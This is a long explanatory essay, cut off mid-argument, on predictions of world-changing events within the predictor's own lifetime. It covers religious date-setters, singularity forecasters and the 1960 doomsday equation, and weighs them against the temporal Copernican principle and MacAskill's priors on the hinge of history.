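# Predictions of a Transformative Event Within the Predictor's Own Lifetime, and the Copernican Principle as a Check on Them

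## What lifetime predictions are, and what the Copernican principle says

People in many periods have expected human life as a whole to end or change permanently soon. Some expected an apocalypse, others human extinction. In recent decades, many have expected a technological singularity, the arrival of superhuman artificial intelligence. Its proponents hold that nobody can picture what happens afterward. A transformative event is an event on this scale, and a lifetime prediction is a prediction that one will happen before the predictor's expected death.

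Critics distrust lifetime predictions for two reasons. First, the people who make them may be choosing the date based on their own hopes and fears. Second, a life is short compared with human history, so it would be quite a coincidence if the largest event in that history fell within any given life. The second reason draws on the Copernican principle, an assumption from astronomy that our position is not special unless evidence shows that it is.

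### Maes's talk and Kelly's law

The best-known evidence about the people who make lifetime predictions comes from a talk that Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave in 1993 at Ars Electronica, a festival of technology and art in Linz, Austria. The talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", was about colleagues of hers who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. Maes collected as many people as she could find who had publicly predicted that minds would be copied, and plotted the years they predicted alongside the years in which they would turn seventy. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, for whom she had earlier worked as a postdoctoral researcher, describes the talk in *Flesh and Machines* (2002), in a passage that Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints. By his account, the two years matched for every person.

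The story is thin evidence. Maes never wrote the talk up and did not keep the data, so nobody can now check how many people she plotted or how close a match had to be. The archived contents list of Ars Electronica's *Festival-Program 1993* (1993) has only one paper under her name, "Building Artificial Creatures". Speakers often depart from their printed contributions, so the list is no reason to doubt that the talk took place, but the story still depends on Brooks's recollection, which he published nine years later. The chart also has a selection problem. Maes could plot only people who had made their predictions public, and someone who expected mind copying in the year 2300 had little reason to do so.

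The writer Kevin Kelly made the story famous. In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), he joined it to a broader remark by the journalist Joel Garreau, whose book *Radical Evolution* covers genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology (Thompson, *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*). Garreau suggested that when people imagine a technology that seems achievable, they tend to expect it within their own lifetime, whether or not it would save them from dying. Kelly named the idea after both Maes and Garreau. The Maes–Garreau point is the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the predictor is still alive, and Kelly sets it one year short of that person's life expectancy. The Maes–Garreau law reads: "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

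The word "law" overstates the evidence for Kelly's statement. He charted a collection of singularity predictions, but he also calls the statement a hypothesis and admits that he had not researched many other predictions to confirm it. The statement is also narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers only favorable predictions about technology, which excludes a preacher's prediction that the Last Judgement will come within ten years and an engineer's prediction that machines will kill everyone.

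### Two lifetime patterns and a fixed horizon

The word "within" is more ambiguous. A date within a person's life could be next year or shortly before death, and Kelly uses both senses. His law requires only that the date come before death, but in his account of Maes's colleagues, their dates cluster right before the years in which they expected to die, which is a much more specific claim. *The Maes-Garreau Law*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts of artificial intelligence, interprets the law as placing dates toward the end of life and judges that Kelly's own collection supports only "a very weakened version" of it.

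The weak lifetime pattern is the claim that predicted dates fall within the predictor's lifetime more often than chance would explain. The strong lifetime pattern is the claim that they cluster just before the predictor's expected death. Both are easy to confuse with the habit of placing an event a fixed number of years ahead, regardless of the current year or when the predictor expects to die. The time between making a prediction and the predicted date is the prediction horizon. Under this habit the horizon stays the same, so later predictions give later dates. Stuart Armstrong, in *AI timeline predictions*, treats this as a rival stereotype to Kelly's law, in which new technologies are always twenty to thirty years off.

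Suppose a forecaster named Ines is 45 in 2026 and expects to die in 2066, at 85. An interviewer asks her in 2026 when the transformative event will happen, and asks again when she is older.

| Year of interview | Her age | Date under the weak pattern | Date under the strong pattern | Date under a fixed 20-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 45 | Probably before 2066 | About 2064 | 2046 |
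| 2046 | 65 | Probably before 2066 | About 2064 | 2066 |
| 2056 | 75 | Probably before 2066 | About 2064 | 2076 |

If Ines follows the strong pattern, her predicted date stays the same as she ages. If she uses a fixed horizon, the date moves later as she ages, and by the time she is 75 it falls ten years after her death. But in the first interview, at 45, the fixed horizon also gives a date well within her lifetime. A survey of middle-aged forecasters could therefore find that nearly all of them make lifetime predictions, even if none of them had considered their own deaths.

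Comparing people of different ages in the same year is a better test. Suppose Ines has a 25-year-old colleague who also expects to live to 85, and so to die in 2086. Under the strong pattern, he names a year around 2084, twenty years later than hers. With a fixed horizon, they both name 2046. Kelly's closing example lacks this comparison. Writing in 2007, he points out that the average date predicted for the singularity was 2040, and that most baby boomers, born around 1950, should be dead by then. That fits the strong pattern, but it fits a fixed horizon of 33 years equally well, and we can't distinguish the two from a single date shared by one generation.

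The weak pattern is the hardest to define precisely, because it depends on what "chance" means. No single answer from Ines can establish it. If she drew a year at random from the next hundred, it would fall within her remaining forty years 40% of the time, so a group of people like her who made lifetime predictions at that rate would show no pattern. If she drew from the next fifty years instead, the chance rate would be 80%. Anyone who claims the weak pattern has to say which rate they are comparing against.

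Sceptics also make predictions in terms of their own lifetimes. Brooks's dated forecasts, published on January 1, 2018, included the label "NIML", for "Not In My Lifetime", by which he meant not before 2050.

### The Copernican principle, in space and in time

Copernicus found that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. The view that we are cosmically ordinary is an inference from that finding. American Scientist's *Questioning Copernican Mediocrity* (2017) notes that this inference is sometimes called Copernican mediocrity. It has served cosmologists well. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) credits the idea that our location is not special with leading to the standard models of a universe that looks the same everywhere and in every direction. Those models went on to predict the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills the sky.

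Gott also explains why the principle works. By definition, only a few of the many places where intelligent observers could be are special, so an observer who knows nothing else about her location should expect it to be ordinary.

The same argument seems to apply to moments as well as places: few moments are special and many are not, so yours probably is not. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) states this version of the principle as the claim that when you observe something in progress, your observation does not occur at a special time. The paper goes on to attack what Gott builds on this idea, a formula that estimates how much longer something will last from its present age.

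The essayist Freddie deBoer uses the principle differently in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*. He wants commentators, especially those who write about AI, to start by assuming that they do not live in a particularly important period of human history. The philosopher Derek Parfit held the opposing view, that we live at the most important time there has been, the "hinge of history". MacAskill, in *Are we living at the hinge of history*, calls this claim striking.

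Gott's version is about where we stand between the beginning and the end of something, while deBoer's is about how much our period matters. The counting argument applies to deBoer's version only if important periods are rare. By definition, there is only one most important period, but very important periods might be common, and then a random draw could easily land on one.

Another reason for care in extending the principle from place to time is that, on at least one cosmological measure, it holds for place but fails for time. The physicist Daniel Holz points out that observers anywhere in the universe today should see the same large-scale picture as we do, but that we happen to live at a privileged time, just when dark energy, the component behind the accelerating expansion of the universe, is starting to dominate.

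None of this refutes the temporal principle, because its defenders offer it as a starting assumption. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) says he would not use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, since the guests are there to see a special moment, its beginning. deBoer likewise allows that we could be living in a special time, but he asks for extraordinary evidence before anyone says so.

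### Prior, posterior, reference class and clock

What counts as enough evidence is a question about probability. A *prior* is the probability that someone gives to a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence, and a *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. Scott Alexander gives an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. The prior probability that a given baby is born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but if you look out of the maternity ward window and see the Hollywood sign, your posterior should be close to 100%.

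Gott illustrates the arithmetic with two urns, one holding balls numbered 1 to 10 and the other holding balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random, so your prior odds are even, and then draw ball number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in 1,000 from the large one, so the draw is 100 times more probable if you picked the small urn. Multiplying the even prior odds by 100 gives posterior odds of 100 to 1 for the small urn, or a probability of about 99%.

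With the urns, everyone can see what the draw is from. Real cases are rarely that clear, so somebody has to choose the *reference class*, the set of times, people or cases from which one treats one's own as a random draw. Car insurers do this every day. A driver may be under 25, live in a quiet village and own a small car, and each of those groups has a different accident rate. All the rates may be accurate, but which one counts as her risk depends on the group the insurer puts her in.

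A *clock* here means the quantity over which someone assumes an event to be evenly spread. Tyres, for example, wear out mainly with distance, so a taxi's tyres may be finished within a year while those on a rarely driven car have hardly begun to wear. Anyone who predicted tyre changes by the calendar would be badly wrong about both cars because they had chosen the wrong clock, even if their arithmetic was correct.

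Alexander, loosely following the philosopher Toby Ord, measures history differently for different events. For asteroid strikes he counts calendar years, because strikes are spread evenly over them. For the birth of the greatest playwright in history he counts people, because a century with more people has more chances to produce one. For the most important invention he counts technical and economic progress. An eighty-year life may be a tiny fraction of history by one measure and a sizeable fraction by another, so two people who both accept that their position in history is random can still give very different priors for a transformative event in their own lifetime.

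### Two questions and three views

Arguments about lifetime predictions often confuse the question of whether the predictors are reliable with the question of how probable the event is.

Suppose a man phones his doctor every winter, sure that he has pneumonia, and has been wrong nine times. The doctor learns almost nothing from his tenth call, because he would have phoned whether or not he was ill. His chance of having pneumonia is still that of a man of his age and health in January, so she should still listen to his chest. Similarly, a prediction that someone would have made whether or not it was true leaves the posterior equal to the prior, and gives no reason to go below it.

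Maes's chart, Kelly's law and Dan Luu's work all bear on the reliability of the people making predictions. Luu took futurists from a Wikipedia list and checked old predictions they had made against what happened. AI Impacts points out that if wishful thinking drives the predicted dates, they will be poor guides, because what people wish has no bearing on when the technology will arrive. The Copernican principle bears on the probability of the event itself, and would do so even if nobody had ever made a prediction. deBoer combines the two arguments when he argues from the shortness of a life and then adds that human psychology inclines us to overrate our own time. Both points may be right, but they need separate evidence.

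Three views dominate the dispute. The first is that lifetime predictions are an error prophets and futurists have made for centuries, so new ones deserve little weight. The second, deBoer's, is that we should presume our own time to be ordinary until very strong evidence shows otherwise. The third, Alexander's, is that our own time is measurably unusual in how many people are alive and how fast technology and the economy are changing, so a transformative event within a present-day lifetime was never very improbable.

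## The historical record of prophets and futurists who expected the great event in their own time

People who regard lifetime predictions as a recurring error usually cite a long list of predicted dates that passed without the event. The predictor's age matters as much as the date, because without it we can't distinguish a lifetime prediction from any other mistaken prediction.

### The first Christians

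Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, from about AD 50, is probably the oldest surviving Christian text. Some members of the church in Thessalonica had died, and the others feared that the dead would miss Christ's return. Paul reassured them that the dead would rise first, and that "we who are alive, who are left" would then join them in the clouds. He set no date, and in the next chapter he wrote that the day would come like a thief in the night. The plainer reading of his "we" is that Paul, then probably in his forties or fifties, thought he had a good chance of living to see Christ's return, though some interpreters take it to mean whichever Christians are alive at the time. In later letters he writes about his own death as a real possibility.

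Paul's readers had to adjust their expectations when they began to die too. The second letter of Peter, which most scholars date to well after Paul's death, contains a reply to scoffers who ask what became of Christ's promised return: for God, a thousand years are like one day.

Mark 13 is the harder case. Jesus describes the destruction of the Temple in Jerusalem and the Son of Man coming in clouds, then says "this generation" will not pass away until all these things have happened. Two verses later, he adds that nobody knows the day or the hour. Albert Schweitzer argued in 1906 that Jesus expected the end of the world within his hearers' lifetimes and was wrong, and Dale Allison has more recently defended a version of that view. N. T. Wright reads the clouds and falling stars as traditional prophetic imagery for the fall of the Temple. Roman soldiers destroyed it in AD 70, about forty years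 after Jesus spoke, so on Wright's reading the prediction came true on time. Other interpreters take "generation" to mean the Jewish people, or the generation alive when the signs begin. These readings are harder to defend because elsewhere in Mark the word refers to Jesus's contemporaries.

Later prophets could reuse the saying by choosing a new generation. Hal Lindsey, who was 40 when he published *The Late Great Planet Earth* in 1970, counted a generation of about forty years from the founding of Israel in 1948. Christianity Today's *Apocalypse Not* (2008) lists the resulting date, 1988, as one of several failures.

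### From William Miller to September 2025

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist lay preacher in upstate New York, calculated his date from the Book of Daniel, which says that 2,300 days will pass before "the sanctuary" is cleansed. He counted each day as a year, started from a Persian decree of 457 BC about Jerusalem, and arrived at 1843. In *Time Proved in Fifteen Ways*, he reached the same year by other methods. For one of them, he took the "seven times" of punishment in Leviticus as seven years of 360 days, again counted each day as a year, and measured the resulting 2,520 years from the captivity of King Manasseh of Judah.

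Miller, born in 1782, had worked out his date by the age of 36. He first preached it at 49, and expected Christ between March 1843 and March 1844, when he would be 61 or 62. His date stayed the same for 25 years while he aged, so he was not always placing the event a fixed number of years ahead. The date fell only a few years before his death in 1849, which fits the strong lifetime pattern. But he calculated it from the Book of Daniel and a starting year, and other students of Daniel had reached years close to his.

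When March 1844 passed, Samuel Snow, a younger preacher in the movement, recalculated and announced 22 October. Miller endorsed the new date only shortly before it arrived. Corfield's *How Does Increasing Knowledge About Future Times Impact upon the Art of Prophecy?* (2025) reports that many American families sold their homes and businesses and went into the mountains with stores of food. Stories about the Millerites were exaggerated as people retold them, though, and historians have largely rejected the most famous one, that they waited in white robes.

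Most of Miller's followers gave up after what became known as the Great Disappointment. In *William Miller's Apology and Defence* (1845), Miller acknowledged that he had confidently expected Christ to return in 1843–44 and owed the public an explanation, but he still thought the return was near. Under the heading *Definiteness of Prophetic Time*, he wrote that he had never been positive about any particular day. Other believers kept the date of 22 October but decided that Christ had begun a new work in heaven that day, and the Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of this group. In 1856 its prophet, Ellen White, reported that an angel had told her that some of the people at a conference she attended would still be alive when Jesus came, but all of them died long ago.

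Charles Taze Russell, born in 1852, founded the Bible Student movement from which Jehovah's Witnesses descend. Like Miller, he counted 2,520 years, but he started from 606 BC and so expected human governments to end in 1914, when he would be 62. World War I began that year instead. The movement's leaders then taught that Christ had begun to rule invisibly in 1914, and that some people who had seen that year would live to see the end.

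The promise could hold only while someone who had seen 1914 was still alive, and the Watch Tower Society, the movement's publisher, kept adjusting it as those people aged. In 1968, its magazine *Awake!* counted people who had been about 15 in 1914. By 1984, *The Watchtower* was counting people who had been babies that year. In 1995, the Society stopped tying the generation to the length of a human life, and in 2010 it taught that the generation consists of two overlapping groups, the second of which never saw 1914. Some Witnesses had sold their homes ahead of 1975, which the Society's publications had singled out as the end of 6,000 years of human history.

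Harold Camping, president of the American broadcaster Family Radio, predicted that Christ would return in 1994, when he was 73. His better-known prediction was that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May 2011, when he was 89. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC and read God's seven days' warning to Noah as 7,000 years, because 2 Peter says that a day is like a thousand years to the Lord. That verse had earlier been used to explain why Christ had not yet returned. Family Radio paid for billboards across the United States, and Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired New York transit worker, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements. Afterwards, Camping said that a spiritual judgement had taken place on 21 May and that the physical end would come on 21 October. In 2012 he admitted that he had been wrong and called his date-setting sinful.

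Joshua Mhlakela, a South African, also predicted that the rapture, in which believers are taken up to heaven, would come on 23 or 24 September 2025. He said in an online interview that Jesus had given him the date in a vision in 2018, and the claim spread widely on TikTok. Some believers sold their homes and belongings, according to *Avstrijski znanstvenik napovedal datum konca sveta* (2025), a report in the tabloid Slovenske novice that identifies none of them. When nothing happened, some moved the date to early October. The predicted date was seven years after the vision, soon enough that almost anyone making the prediction would expect to live to see it.

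### Forecasts of superhuman machines

In the twentieth century, scientists and engineers began to make similar predictions based on trends and computer programs rather than scripture. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He and his colleagues had written programs that proved theorems in logic, and he believed they had discovered how people solve problems in general. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in the same year that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better one. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the century.

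The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the predicted event its best-known name, the singularity, in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Extrapolating from steady improvements in computer hardware, he predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if that intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, extrapolated further, arguing that progress speeds up because technologies help to produce their successors. In 1999 he predicted human-level machine intelligence for 2029, and in 2005 he predicted the singularity for 2045.

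| Predictor | Year of prediction | Age then | Date set | Age on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | 1965 | 48 or 49 | 1985 | 68 or 69 |
| Good | 1965 | 48 | By the end of 2000 | Up to 84 |
| Vinge | 1993 | 48 | 2005–2030 | 60 to 86 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 50 | 2029 | 81 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 57 | 2045 | 97 |

Simon's and Good's predictions both failed within their lifetimes. Neither man had followers as Miller did, so nobody had sold a house in expectation of the event, and other researchers went on to set later dates. Vinge died in 2024, aged 79, before the end of the period he had predicted. Kurzweil's two dates have not yet arrived.

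The table seems to favour the weak lifetime pattern, but 2045 is a lifetime prediction only by Kurzweil's own estimate of how long he will live, since a man of 57 would not normally expect to reach 97. In a 2001 essay he told readers that most of them would probably live to see the singularity, because within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to remaining life expectancy every year. That did not happen, and by 2016 he was predicting that rate of medical progress for 2029. His date for it had slipped by 18 years in 15 years, while his date for human-level machine intelligence had not changed.

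### Dates beyond the predictor's own life

Augustine, the most influential theologian of the Latin church, refused to set a date. He read the thousand years in the Book of Revelation as the age of the church, which had begun with Christ's first coming, so he saw no future millennium to count down to. In *The City of God* he told people calculating the years left to relax their fingers. In a letter of about 419 to Hesychius, a bishop who thought the signs pointed to an early end, he compared three servants waiting for their master. One expects him soon, another expects him late, and the third admits he does not know. Augustine preferred the third, who cannot turn out to be wrong.

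Most Western Christians held his reading of the thousand years for almost 1,500 years, as Christianity Today notes. This is strong evidence against the claim that date-setting is the normal Christian habit. Miller and Camping are famous partly because most of their fellow believers thought it unwise to set dates.

Isaac Newton calculated a date for the end that fell centuries after his own death. In a manuscript note from after 1705, when he was in his sixties or older, he took a prophetic period of 1,260 days as years, started it in AD 800, and got 2060. He wrote that the end might come later, but that he saw no reason for it to come sooner. He said he wanted to stop the "rash conjectures" of people who kept predicting the end and discrediting the prophecies when their predictions failed.

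Newton, Miller and Russell all counted each day in biblical prophecy as a year. They reached 2060, 1843 and 1914 because they chose different periods and starting years, and scripture offers many of both. An interpreter could probably find a date within his own lifetime or a safely remote one, whichever he wanted.

Christopher Columbus expected the world to end in 1656, a century and a half after he died, so his date does not fit the lifetime pattern. He still gave himself a central part in the event. He believed that God had made him the messenger of the new heaven and the new earth, and that his voyages would help missionaries reach the rest of the world before the end. In the early 1740s, the New England theologian Jonathan Edwards was impressed by a religious revival around him and wrote that it might be the dawn of God's promised work. After the revival faded, he put the millennium around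 the year 2000.

### The doomsday equation of 1960

The most precise secular doomsday prediction also gave a date outside its main author's lifetime. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, was 48 and would have had to live to 115 to see that date. He died in 2002, according to the biographical note in his *Understanding Understanding* (2003). Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students and could reasonably have hoped to reach 2026, so for them it was a prediction within their own lifetimes.

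In ordinary exponential growth, a population grows by the same percentage every year. Biologists often assume that the percentage falls as numbers rise, because individuals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the opposite for human beings. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming whatever holds it back. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the size of the population:

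dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the number of people, t is the year, and a₀ and k are constants. When k is close to 1, doubling the population also doubles its growth rate. Solving the equation gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where K is another constant and t₀ is doomsday. As t approaches t₀, the quantity in brackets shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. An exponential curve never does that, however long it runs.

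The three authors fitted this curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They found that k was 0.99, K was 179 billion and t₀ was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. Since k is almost 1, the population roughly doubles each time the time left halves. The formula gives 1.9 billion people 100 years before doomsday, 3.7 billion 50 years before and 7.4 billion 25 years before.

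The decimal .87 falls in mid-November, but the exact day was a joke, since the estimate had an error of years on either side. Von Foerster chose it partly because it was his birthday, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). He also did not believe that people would multiply to infinity. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that he was using the equation to draw attention to the dangers of accelerating growth.

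For three decades the curve predicted world population well. Umpleby's list of follow-up papers includes a 1987 *Science* paper titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, also finds the real population ahead of the curve in 1994, while IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) has it falling behind from about 1993. The actual and predicted populations were so close then that the disagreement hardly matters, but they diverged quickly afterwards.

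| Middle of year | Population from the equation | United Nations estimate | Yearly growth rate from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 billion | 7.0 billion | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 15.5% |

The last column shows why the curve had to fail eventually. A year before doomsday the population would have to be growing at 99% a year, which would mean roughly two births a year for every woman alive, including children and grandmothers, even if nobody died. But growth slowed long before reaching that biological limit. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, soon after the paper appeared, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). Population had been growing fast because medicine, hygiene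 and better food kept more children alive, according to Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026). As fewer children died, parents chose to have fewer children, and contraception and the move to cities helped lower birth rates. The paper's equation described the shape of the growth without modelling births and deaths separately, so nothing in it could reverse the acceleration.

They also proposed a remedy, a "peoplo-stat" that would control population by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, and they mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one way to do it. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, IBTimes UK reports. Most countries did not need such a tax to lower theirs. On 13 November 2026, researchers held a Doomsday Conference in a Vienna palace to discuss the prediction and more recent threats.

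Von Foerster and his students calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years of their own date, and Napoleon to within 30. Anyone who fits the same population curve gets roughly the same date, whatever their age, which is evidence against attributing all such predictions to the predictor's hopes and fears. Von Foerster and his students were wrong because they assumed that an accelerating trend would continue.

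### Lifetime predictions that came true

Some bold predictions about technology came true within the predictor's lifetime. In 1923 Hermann Oberth, a physicist from Transylvania who was then about 29, opened his book *Die Rakete zu den Planetenräumen* (*The Rocket into Planetary Space*) with four claims: the technology of the day could produce machines that rose above the atmosphere, improved versions could escape the Earth's gravity, they could carry people, and under certain economic conditions they might be worth building. He added that such conditions could arise within a few decades. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth 38 years after the book appeared, and Oberth, at 75, watched Apollo 11 leave for the Moon.

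H. G. Wells was 47 when he published *The World Set Free* in 1914. In the novel, a scientist learns to release the energy of atoms in 1933, and nations fight with atomic bombs in the 1950s. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States used atomic bombs in 1945, the year before Wells died. A novel is weak evidence of foresight, since novelists invent many things that never happen. The physicist Leo Szilard's view of the book is stronger evidence. In 1934, aged 36, he sent pages of it to the industrialist Hugo Hirst. He called the story "moonshine", but added that the writers' forecast of industrial uses of the new physics might prove more accurate than the scientists'. Eight years later, Szilard helped to build the first nuclear reactor.

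Arthur C. Clarke overestimated how long communications satellites would take to arrive. In a letter to the magazine *Wireless World* in February 1945, when he was 27, he described satellites that would keep pace with the Earth's rotation and relay broadcasts, and guessed that they were perhaps half a century away. The first geostationary satellite, Syncom 3, was launched in 1964.

None of the successfully predicted events quite matches the Last Judgement. Nuclear weapons come closest to a transformative event, because they gave people the means to destroy much of what they had built, but they have not ended human life or changed all of it. The successes refute only the careless version of the first view, which treats any prediction dated within the predictor's lifetime as fantasy. Oberth and Szilard could say which physical process they meant and what remained to be worked out, and Simon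 thought that he could too.

### What a list of failures leaves out

The cases show that sincerity and effort don't prevent error. Miller studied for years and Fitzpatrick staked his savings, and both were wrong. If a method can produce almost any date, as counting each prophetic day as a year can, another date from that method deserves very little weight, however confident the predictor is.

Lists of failed prophecies don't give a failure rate, and they exaggerate how often people choose dates in their own lifetimes. Suppose two preachers had made predictions in 1950, one for 1980 and the other for 2250. The first would now be on lists of failed prophecies, but the second couldn't be added until after 2250. Newton's date of 2060 has not yet arrived, and Augustine gave no date, so neither can be counted as a failure. A list of failures therefore overrepresents short-range predictions, even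 if prophets as a whole don't favor them.

Counting the failures is also misleading, because many of them come from related calculations and are closer to one repeated mistake than to many independent ones. The Millerites produced more than one date in 1844 alone, the Adventists inherited Miller's scheme, and Russell borrowed its 2,520-year period.

Christianity Today observes that every earlier prediction of an imminent end of the world has been wrong. If a prediction of human extinction had been right, nobody would have been left to write the article. The record of failures is therefore weaker evidence about extinction than a similar run of failed weather forecasts would be about rain. This limitation does not apply to Simon's prediction about machines, because people could have lived alongside the machines and written about them.

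Some predictions may fail because the warning led people to prevent the disaster. Hindustan Times gives the example of the ozone layer, where alarming forecasts, backed by growing evidence of damage, led governments to act. A list that records only whether the disaster happened would count those forecasts as failures, along with Camping's. To measure how often people expect the great event within their own lifetimes, researchers would need to collect predictions regardless of how they turned out and record the age of each person who made one.

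## The case for assuming that our own time is ordinary

The failures of Miller, Camping and Simon are evidence about people who name dates. Freddie deBoer argues instead from the enormous number of years in which our lives could have fallen, and the philosopher William MacAskill from the enormous number of people we could have been. Both conclude that anyone who thinks we live at the great turning point of history should start out doubting it.

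### One life in 300,000 years

deBoer wrote his essay against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom he accuses of constantly telling readers that humanity is about to change beyond recognition. He takes modern humans to be about 250,000 years old and supposes, conservatively, that they will last another 50,000. Harari might, with luck, live for 100 of those 300,000 years. deBoer then asks how likely it is that Harari's life overlaps with the most important period in human history.

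DeBoer's answer, 0.33%, is ten times too high. As Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten, a hundred years out of 300,000 is 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000. The error only weakens deBoer's own argument, since the correct figure makes an overlap look even less likely. If humanity lasts a million years in all, a century's share falls further, to 0.01%.

Even the corrected figure isn't quite the chance of an overlap, which also depends on how long the period lasts. If the most important period lasts a century, a 100-year life has about 200 chances in 300,000 of overlapping with it, or 0.067%. If it lasts 900 years, the chance is 1,000 in 300,000, which happens to be the 0.33% that deBoer first gave. If it lasts thousands of years, as the spread of farming did, the chance is above 1%. deBoer also asks how likely Harari is to overlap with any particularly important period, but he can't calculate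 that without saying how many such periods there are.

All these figures measure time in calendar years. To correct the folk belief that the living outnumber the dead, deBoer mentions in passing that about 7% of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. That share is about 200 times his corrected figure.

### Has progress slowed down?

One objection to treating all years alike is that the last two centuries look nothing like the 10,000 years before them. On the usual charts of economic growth, a flat line shoots up in the 1800s. deBoer replies that the scale of these charts hides a sharp fall in growth that began about fifty years ago. He thinks electrification, sanitation, germ theory, flight and the other great advances of roughly 1830 to 1970 changed people's lives far more than the iPhone has.

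deBoer returns to the point in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring*, this time with numbers. In 1900, about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday. The figure fell to about 30 by 1950 and about 20 by 1970, and it is slightly under 6 today. American households spent about half their budgets on food in 1870 and about 15% in 1970. deBoer expects the objection that infant mortality was bound to level off because it has so little further to fall, and he answers that this rather proves his point.

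The decline in infant mortality has slowed. But a death rate can't go below zero, so it has to flatten eventually, however fast medicine is advancing. This makes it a poor measure of whether progress in general has slowed. Better evidence comes from economists such as Robert Gordon and Dietrich Vollrath, whom MacAskill cites for the view that growth in the leading economies is already slowing.

Even if deBoer is right about the slowdown, it is awkward to defend the ordinariness of our time by pointing out that it comes straight after an extraordinary one. The years from 1830 to 1970 make up less than 0.05% of his 300,000, and by his own account they were full of changes that transformed ordinary life. A woman born in 1870 who followed his principle would have presumed that nothing extraordinary would happen in her lifetime, and she would have been badly wrong. One such failure doesn't refute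 a starting assumption, which only has to be right for most people. But the slowdown also covers only the last fifty years, while the people deBoer is criticising are making claims about the next fifty.

### What evidence deBoer would accept

deBoer demands extraordinary evidence partly because he thinks people are inclined to overrate their own time. In *The Rage of the AI Guy* he traces that inclination to consciousness itself, which makes it hard for anyone to avoid feeling that they live in a special place and time.

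In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling quotes deBoer's offer to bet that the economy will remain basically "normal" through February 2029, judged by unemployment, GDP, wages and inequality. DeBoer prefers these measures because "the Singularity" has no scientific definition, so its believers can keep changing the criteria for it.

This is a fair way to find out whether a transformation has happened, but it is much less useful for predicting one, since unemployment would rise only once the transformation was under way. Anyone who waited for that evidence would have waited too long to prepare. Using deBoer's principle ahead of time requires knowing how much weight to give weaker, earlier evidence, and that depends on how low the starting probability is. MacAskill tried to estimate a starting probability for a related claim.

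### MacAskill's definition of influence

MacAskill asks whether people who want to do as much good as possible should spend their money now or invest it for later altruists to spend. At a real return of 5% a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so there is a strong case for waiting unless the present offers opportunities that later centuries won't. He therefore defines the *influentialness* of a time as the amount of good one can expect to do by directly spending, rather than investing, a unit of resources at that time.

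Under this definition, influence depends on what people could knowingly have done, whether or not they did it. Someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of entering politics, would have been highly influential even if she never tried. A hunter-gatherer who could have altered the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, would not have been. MacAskill compares people as well as periods, because a poor farmer in the Central African Republic can't take up opportunities that may be open to a rich philanthropist alive at the same time.

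He states the hinge of history claim as "We are among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. "Very most influential" could mean, for example, the top million. Some people believe the claim because they think new weapons and engineered diseases have made this the most dangerous period humanity will ever face, and that the danger will pass if we get through the next few centuries. Others believe it because they expect someone will soon build a technology, probably superhuman AI, that allows one set of values to control the rest of history.

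### One in a million trillion

MacAskill bases his prior for this claim on the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of all observers in your reference class. If *m* people out of *n* have some property, your prior probability of having it is *m*/*n*. Scotland has about 5.4 million inhabitants, so the prior probability that a given inhabitant is one of the 100 funniest people in the country is 1 in 54,000.

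The same calculation for influence needs an estimate of how many people are still to come. MacAskill builds one up in steps:

- The Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. With only a billion people in each century, that makes 10,000 trillion people.
- The Milky Way has about a hundred billion stars. If our descendants settled 0.1% of them, with as many people around each star as on Earth, there would be a trillion trillion people.
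- A million people out of a trillion trillion is one in a million trillion.

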